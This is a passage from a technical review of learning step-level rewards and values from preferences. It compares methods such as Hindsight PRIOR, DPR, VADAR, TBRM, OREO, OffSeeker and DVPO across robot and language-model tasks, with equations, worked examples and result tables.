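The importance weights are harder to justify. The network learns them from the same labels as the rewards, and the labels constrain only the weighted sum. A reward of 10 with a weight of 0.1 contributes as much to the sum as a reward of 2 with a weight of 0.5. Kim and colleagues give the policy learner only $\hat r_t$, so it would receive 10 in one case and 2 in the other. On LL and RR, the problem already has too many unknowns, and the weights add more.

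Kim and colleagues checked the weights by looking at examples. In two plotted segments from a large maze, the weights rose sharply when the four-legged robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. These are plausible critical moments, but the policy learner's success doesn't show whether the weights are right, because policy learning doesn't use them.

With human labels, Preference Transformer averaged 49 on four Ant Maze datasets, compared with 20 for the standard model and 59 for the true rewards. On four locomotion datasets, it scored 84, compared with 62 for the standard model. Later experiments found a smaller difference. HPL's developers reran both methods on the same locomotion datasets and human labels, and the lead shrank from 21 points to 3. Pang and colleagues used crowdsourced labels on nine locomotion datasets and got 71 with a transformer and 73 with a plain network,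 both followed by IQL.

Verma and Metcalf took the attention weights from a different network. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a transformer to predict the next state from the steps before it, without using the labels. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ shows how much the prediction draws on step $t$. A second loss then encourages the reward model to divide each segment's estimated return in proportion to these weights:

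$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha_t\hat R\big)^2.$$

Here $H$ is the length of the segment. The idea is that a step that helps predict what comes next is probably one the judge noticed. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that this is an assumption and that different people may find different states important. The attention weights would be the same whichever step earned the reward, because they depend only on how the environment behaves.

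The loss also works poorly on segments that contain both good and bad steps. Attention weights are never negative, so every step's target has the same sign as the segment's total. RR has a return of 2, so the loss can't lower R's reward at step two to its true value of −1. On its own, the loss doesn't distinguish good segments from bad ones, and it is zero when every reward is zero. This may be why the learner achieved nothing when Verma and Metcalf made the second loss so large that it outweighed the preferences.

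Combined with the labels, the method achieved an average success rate of 66% on robot-arm tasks in online learning, compared with 56% for PEBBLE, the algorithm it extends. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Dividing returns equally among the steps was generally no better than PEBBLE, so the attention weights evidently contained useful information. However, exaggerating the differences between the weights did not improve results further.

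How the weights enter the loss may matter as much as their source. Gao and colleagues put SPW's demonstration-based weights into Hindsight PRIOR's second loss and tested the combination on three tasks. With 200 labels, it averaged 36%, while SPW averaged 61% with the same weights. They think the second loss conflicted with the preferences.

Attention can also reflect position rather than importance. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that language models give extra attention to the beginning and end of a text and too little to the middle. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict an episode's return and uses its attention to divide that return among the steps, but states that recovering the true immediate rewards from delayed ones is infeasible with current methods. *Token-weighted Direct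 Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) still uses attention to weight the words of a response, although its mathematics would work with weights from any source.

*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether importance weights are informative. The test compares the weights for a language model's reasoning with equal weights, random weights and inverted weights, which give the least weight to the supposedly important parts. Informative weights should do best, and inverted ones worst. Verma and Metcalf tested equal weights, but random and inverted ones would have shown more directly whether it mattered which steps got the credit.

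### Passing the trajectory's label to every step

DPR, the method of Pang and colleagues, uses no outside information. It treats every step of a preferred trajectory as a good example and every step of a rejected one as a bad example, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If $q(s,a)$ is the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, training maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{preferred}}\log q(s,a)+\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{rejected}}\log\big(1-q(s,a)\big).$$

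The classifier is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from data. Its score is high when it accurately predicts the noise added to a state and action. The step reward is $-\log(1-q)$, averaged over different amounts of noise. A second version, C-DPR, compares how accurately the network predicts the noise when the step is labeled as coming from a preferred trajectory and when it is labeled as coming from a rejected one.

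If the classifier could fit each step separately, $q$ would be the share of that step's appearances in preferred trajectories. In the earlier example with ten pairs of robot clips, the pull appears only in preferred clips, so its reward becomes very large. The fumble appears in ten preferred clips and nine rejected ones, so its reward is only 0.75. Like the standard model, the classifier separates the two steps by how often each occurs in preferred clips. On LL and RR, R gets a reward of 2.13 at both steps and L gets 0.13, so the learner again chooses RR.

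The table gives average scores on nine locomotion datasets with crowdsourced labels.

| Policy learner | Standard model | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 72.7 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| TD3+BC | 45.9 | 51.8 | 79.5 | 81.1 |

The gains are large for two of the three policy learners. On six datasets with a simulated hand, C-DPR raised IQL's average from 20 to 29, but the other two learners scored close to zero with any of the rewards. Pang and colleagues write that they don't know why their approach works better than the Bradley–Terry model.

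One possible reason is that DPR's rewards are always positive, which encourages the hopper to stay upright regardless of the labels. The experiments with fewer labels also suggest that these datasets don't require a very accurate reward. DPR and C-DPR both averaged 65 with IQL using only two comparisons, and C-DPR did slightly better with 50 comparisons than with 2,000.

### Marking the parts of a task

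A long task often has parts that anyone can recognise. To soak a pan, a robot has to pick it up, put it in the sink, pick up a sponge, put that in the pan and turn on the water. Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *VADAR*, record when the robot completes each of these subgoals. Their method, value disaggregation, trains a critic with a separate value $Q(s,a,g)$ for each subgoal $g$. The reward for a subgoal is −1 per step until the robot completes it, and then a small bonus. The policy maximises a weighted sum,

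$$\sum_g w_g\,Q(s,a,g),$$

that includes later subgoals as well as nearer ones. This matters because a robot can complete one part in a way that spoils the next. A policy trained only on the current subgoal put a kettle on a tray where it left no room for the mug.

These marks are evidence of when progress happened, and they would differ in a trajectory that failed at another point. Whether the list includes the right subgoals depends on the person who wrote it. Judges who also care about spilled water, for example, would need a separate mark for that.

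Saxena and colleagues compared their method, value disaggregation, with dense rewards learned from preferences between whole episodes on multi-stage robot manipulation tasks. They gave the preference-based method about 500 initial trajectories, including failures from different stages of training, and up to 10,000 further comparisons during online learning. They report that it needed this variety because a reward model trained only on successes couldn't recognise failures. Value disaggregation still matched or beat it, with the largest gains on the longest tasks.

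In that comparison, only value disaggregation had the subgoals. Saxena and colleagues therefore also trained a separate preference-based reward model for each subgoal and summed the results with the same weights. This version did worse than value disaggregation on all four tasks. On soaking a pan, it learned faster at first but ended lower. On arranging tea and loading a dishwasher, it never improved on the imitation policy it started from. Saxena and colleagues suspect that small errors in the learned rewards accumulated over the long tasks.

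Another experiment by Saxena and colleagues casts doubt on that explanation. The preference-based version added the subgoal rewards together before training a single value function. When they did the same with subgoal rewards recorded by the simulator, the learner also failed on the harder kitchen tasks. Much of the failure could therefore come from combining the rewards too early, which can cause problems even when the rewards are perfect.

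Separate values for the subgoals helped the critic. In one test, a frozen imitation policy proposed four actions at a time, and a critic picked the best. The subgoal critic raised the success rate at arranging tea from 23% to 55%, while a critic trained only on final success left it at 23%. At hanging a tool, the rate rose from 32% to 77% with the subgoal critic and to 44% with the other. These critics learned from demonstrations and recordings of the frozen policy, which is closer to the offline problem than the online learning used in the main experiments.

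### Asking the judge about steps

The most direct way to find out which step mattered is to ask a judge to compare actions at a single step. In the L/R example, the judge could compare L with R at step two. The rewards differ by 1, so three answers in a row for L would give odds of about 20 to 1 that L is better there. Combined with the labels on LL and RR, these answers would be enough to find the best policy.

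Labelling single steps takes much more time on a long task. Kim and colleagues labelled 1,000 pairs of segments from a large maze in one to two hours, or about 4 to 7 seconds per pair. The PAWS experiments on segment length kept the number of labelled steps the same, so single steps needed 64 times as many labels as 64-step segments. At five seconds each, 500 segment comparisons would take about 40 minutes, while 32,000 single-step comparisons would take about 44 hours. People might judge single steps faster than segments, though they would see less context.

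The question must also make clear what the judge should compare. Reaching for a drawer handle achieves nothing by itself, so a judge who considers only the immediate result has no reason to prefer it. If the judge thinks ahead, they will prefer the reach, but their answer then describes the action's value rather than its step reward. A learner that treated such answers as rewards could count the opened drawer twice, once for the reach and again for the pull.

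Marking subgoals avoids much of this work. In Saxena and colleagues' tasks, a completed subgoal normally stays completed, so a person watching a recording of the pan task would need to mark at most five moments, however many steps the recording contained. The person could also wait to see what happened instead of predicting it. In most of the experiments, the simulator supplied the marks. When a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, supplied them for the pan task, the robot learned slightly more slowly but reached a similar success rate.

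## Does value learning help language models on tasks of many steps?

A language model takes hundreds or thousands of steps to search the web or work through a mathematics problem. These tasks have few subgoals that a person can mark, unlike soaking a pan, which has five, so researchers often train the model on a single judgment of the whole attempt.

As before, each action adds a token and the state is all of the text so far, so transitions are deterministic while the model is writing. They become random when something else adds to the text, such as a search engine, a program the model has run or a person who replies.

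The guarantees of Jia and colleagues and of Ren and Xie require data from a single policy that depends only on the current state. Pooled data from several robot controllers can violate this condition, but pooled text can't when the state includes the whole text so far, because that text contains every clue about which model is writing. Including the whole text makes coverage much harder, though, since covering every step then means covering every whole response. If a better model made each token of a 2,048-token response 1% more likely, the whole response would become about 700 million times as likely.

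The labels also differ between studies. A preference label marks which of two attempts is better, while an outcome label marks one attempt as right or wrong, which a program can often check. Researchers can turn outcome labels into preferences by pairing right answers with wrong ones, but they can't recover outcome labels from preferences, because the better of two answers may still be wrong. Neither kind of label identifies which step mattered. Some studies train on stored responses and others on fresh ones that the model writes during training. Much of the evidence for value learning in language models comes from outcome labels, fresh responses or both, so it bears only indirectly on learning from a fixed set of comparisons.

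### One equation for a whole response

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use the language model itself as the value function. The model gives each possible next token a number called a logit. Their method, TBRM, treats the logit as $Q(s,a)$ and defines

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and $V$ is 2.13. Adding 5 to both logits raises $V$ to 7.13 without changing the probabilities. Ordinary text generation does not use the overall level of the logits, so TBRM can store a value there without a second network.

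As in DPO, the objective includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy. The Bellman residual at one step is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

$$e_t = Q(s_t,a_t)-\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

Standard residual minimisation squares each $e_t$ separately, which requires a reward for every token. TBRM adds the residuals up first and then squares the sum. Replacing $Q$ with $V+\log\pi$ makes the values in the middle cancel:

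$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}e_t = V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\frac{R(\tau)}{\beta}.$$

The step rewards now appear only through their total, so the final outcome is enough to calculate the loss.

Subtracting this sum for one response from the sum for another response to the same prompt removes $V(s_1)$ as well. Yuan and colleagues point out that pairwise methods such as DPO use exactly this difference. The value alignment loss does much the same for robots. But TBRM needs a score for each response, so a learner with only preferences would first have to fit a reward model.

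Yuan and colleagues write that the learning procedure itself assigns credit, and they prove that TBRM approaches the best policy if the data cover every policy the network can represent. Without such coverage, an outcome score, like a preference, leaves the reward for each step undetermined. Suppose the learner knows that LL scored 0 and RR scored 2, with $\beta=1$ and a coin-tossing reference. The correct rewards for R, 3 and −1, give a policy with a starting value of 1.98, while an even split, 1 and 1, gives a policy with a starting value of 1.24. Both policies have zero loss, so the learner cannot tell from the two scores that the first is correct.

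The experiments used about 17,400 competition problems, right-or-wrong labels and new responses generated at every training step. The comparison methods were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a separate critic, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function and compares each response's score with the average for the same problem. The table gives average percent accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks.

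| Method | Responses per problem | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With the same number of responses, TBRM led by about one point each time. On the larger model, it also used a third less memory than PPO. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit but came within about a point of TBRM, so finer credit seems to have helped little on these problems. The comparison didn't include DPO, and none of the runs used a fixed dataset.

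### A value for every token

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, made the comparison with DPO offline. Their method, OREO, trains a separate value network alongside the policy. It applies the equation for a whole response from every token onwards, instead of only from the first one. When the only reward comes at the end, the error at token $t$ is

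$$V(s_t)-R(\tau)+\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

On paper, the extra equations add no information about the policy. If a policy satisfies the equation from the first token on every recording, then setting

$$V(s_t)=V(s_1)+\beta\sum_{i<t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

satisfies it from every later token too. Any benefit must therefore come from how a network learns with limited data. The value network reads the unfinished text and can recognise a mistake that resembles mistakes in other answers.

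One example in the paper contains the incorrect sentence "Betty now has \$50 + \$30 = \$80". The value network's estimate for the solution fell from 0.816 before this sentence to 0.385 after it. Suppose the answer fails and earns 0, and the policy hasn't yet moved from the reference. Training then pushes down the token that starts the wrong sentence about 2.1 times as strongly as the token after the sentence. A loss on the whole response would push both down equally. However, training also strongly pushes down correct tokens before the mistake, and only successful answers with a similar beginning can offset this.

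All the methods trained on stored attempts, each labeled as a success or failure. Rejection sampling imitates only the successful attempts, and KTO is similar to DPO but doesn't need preference pairs. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model | MATH, 7B model |
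|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO beat DPO by 2 to 3.5 points. Unlike DPO, OREO can use attempts that don't fit into a pair, such as answers to a problem the model never solved. This could explain part of its lead, but KTO can use those attempts too, and it did no better than DPO.

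A cleaner test comes from a variant of OREO that keeps the value network but trains the policy with one error for the whole response. It did worse than the standard token-level version on both benchmarks. Another variant, with one error per sentence-like reasoning step, did about as well as the standard version. Wang and colleagues suspect that values at single tokens are too noisy for the finest division to help. These tests used only the smaller model.

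The value network is also useful after training. It was used in a search that kept seven partial solutions at a time and tried seven continuations of each. This raised accuracy by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem part of MATH, compared with greedily generating a single answer. Some of that gain comes from the extra attempts.

Later methods keep the soft Bellman equation but change how the model is trained. *ShiQ* (2025) derives a Q-learning loss that starts from the reference policy and passes rewards back over several steps at once. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a fixed dataset with new samples, so it isn't a purely offline test.

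### When the environment replies

The case for a separate value function is stronger when the task involves chance. TBRM computes a single error for a whole attempt, so it mishandles luck in the same way as the tested version of PVO. Suppose a search has the same rewards as the earlier gamble, 10 one time in five and −1 otherwise. Even with correct values and $\beta=1$, the words written after a lucky result always get an error of −8.8, so training makes them more likely whether or not they helped. OREO can avoid this because its value network can learn that the state after a lucky result is worth 10, which leaves no error to assign to the later words.

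This may partly explain why OREO's largest lead over DPO came in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent has up to 40 steps and doesn't know where objects are until it looks. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on stored attempts labelled as successes or failures. In unfamiliar rooms, OREO completed 79.1% of 134 tasks and DPO 69.4%, a difference of 13 tasks. In familiar rooms, OREO completed 80.7% of 140 tasks and DPO 64.3%. However, rejection sampling reached 79.3% in familiar rooms, only two tasks behind OREO, so imitating successes worked nearly as well there. In unfamiliar rooms, rejection sampling did no better than DPO.

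*SWEET-RL* (2025) reports a similar advantage on tasks where an agent works with someone over several turns. It trains a reward model for each turn, using information the agent won't have when deployed. Compared with DPO on whole conversations, this raised the success rate by 6% in programming tasks and the win rate by 5.4% in web design. It is hard to credit these gains to value learning alone, because the extra information can show which turns were useful in a way that the final outcome can't.

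*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) argues that methods like DPO struggle on tasks with many turns because the reward usually comes only at the end. It also concludes that offline training isn't the only reason DPO lags behind PPO, which suggests that training DPO on newly generated responses wouldn't be enough to match PPO.

### Research agents trained with DPO

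The best counterexample is *OffSeeker*, a research agent that searches the web, opens pages and runs code. Solving one of its synthetic training questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls. The 8-billion-parameter agent first learned to imitate about 33,000 successful trajectories. It then generated several attempts at each task, and another language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per task, about 21,000 in all. The agent then trained on these stored pairs with DPO, without running more searches.

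| Benchmark | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average. The gains are small compared with what imitation had already achieved, and the largest amounts to four more correct answers on the 103 questions in GAIA's text-only set. In a separate test, versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters also improved on both benchmarks, though the smaller version gained only 0.4 points on the Chinese benchmark.

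DPO on whole trajectories can evidently improve an agent even when chance affects the outcome and no label singles out a step. Three features of the data probably helped. The attempts came from the model that DPO then trained, so they covered its likely behaviour well. Each task contributed only its best and worst attempts, which made wrong labels less likely. The judge also assessed the logic of each attempt, so the labels reflected more than the final answer. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO doesn't depend on how its samples were generated, but that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

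*OffSeeker* doesn't include a value-learning method trained on the same pairs, so its results can't show that values are unnecessary. WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, did better than the paper's agent on three of the six benchmarks and worse on the other three. Online training added 7 to 16 points on four of these benchmarks for the 30-billion-parameter agent WebSailor-v2, but it changed three scores by at most 3 points for the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive.

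### Does a critic know more than the preferences?

The standard way to train a chatbot is to fit a reward model to preferences, then train a critic on the reward model's scores while the policy learns. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, argue that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The preferences are fixed, the reward model learns only from them, and the critic learns about them only through the reward model. They conclude that the two stages are "informationally equivalent" to training a value model on the preferences directly. Their method, decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), trains this value model once, freezes it and uses it to guide the policy on new responses.

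The argument is right about what the judge wants. A critic can't recover how RR's total is divided among its steps if a reward model couldn't.

The value of a partial text also depends on which model will finish it, however, because a strong model may recover from a start that a weak one wouldn't. A critic that trains alongside the policy can learn from fresh responses how well the current policy recovers, but the preference data don't include those responses. Huang and colleagues try to compensate by showing samples of the policy's other answers to the value model, and they acknowledge that a frozen critic can't adapt as the policy changes.

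Two methods can also rank responses differently when trained on the same labels. To train on preferences directly, DVPO gives the preferred response a score of 1 and the other a score of −1. Suppose four responses to one prompt have true returns of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and a Bradley–Terry judge repeatedly compares 1 with 0, 3 with 5, and 0 with 5. The response worth 1 wins 73% of its comparisons and gets an average score of 0.46. The response worth 3 wins only 12% and gets −0.76, because it was compared with a better response. A value model that fits these averages ranks the two in the wrong order. A Bradley–Terry reward model can recover the right order, because the comparison of 0 with 5 links the other two pairs.

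Huang and colleagues support their claim with a lemma showing that both ways of estimating values lead to nearly the same policy updates. But they assume that the reward model is accurate at every recorded step and that both estimates are close to the true values, which is most of what is in dispute. Under these assumptions, the two estimates must be close to each other. The lemma doesn't show that preferences between whole responses can produce accurate estimates, and with only LL and RR they can't.

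The experiments suggest that the reward model is unnecessary in practice. Huang and colleagues used the same data to train two value models, one on a reward model's scores and the other directly on the preferences. The model trained on scores ranked 64.5% of new pairs correctly, and the one trained on preferences ranked 67.9% correctly. But ranking complete responses is a weak test of the values at single tokens, as it was for robots.

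The paper's example of token values is not very reassuring. In reply to a question about Beijing "as an island", one response correctly says that it is not an island and another says that it is. The value model gave "not" a fairly high value of 0.21, but it gave "an" −0.46 in the correct response, where it comes right after "not", and −0.48 in the wrong one. If these values were accurate forecasts, adding "an" to the correct response would have made it much less promising.

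DVPO's policies scored well on chat benchmarks. Starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.3 for PPO and 32.6 for DPO. Starting from the base model, it barely beat PPO, 11.8 to 11.7, though each training step took about a third less time. But the value model was trained on an existing reward model's scores in the first experiment and on numerical ratings in the second. Neither experiment therefore tests a policy guided by values learned directly from preferences, or involves a long task with tools.
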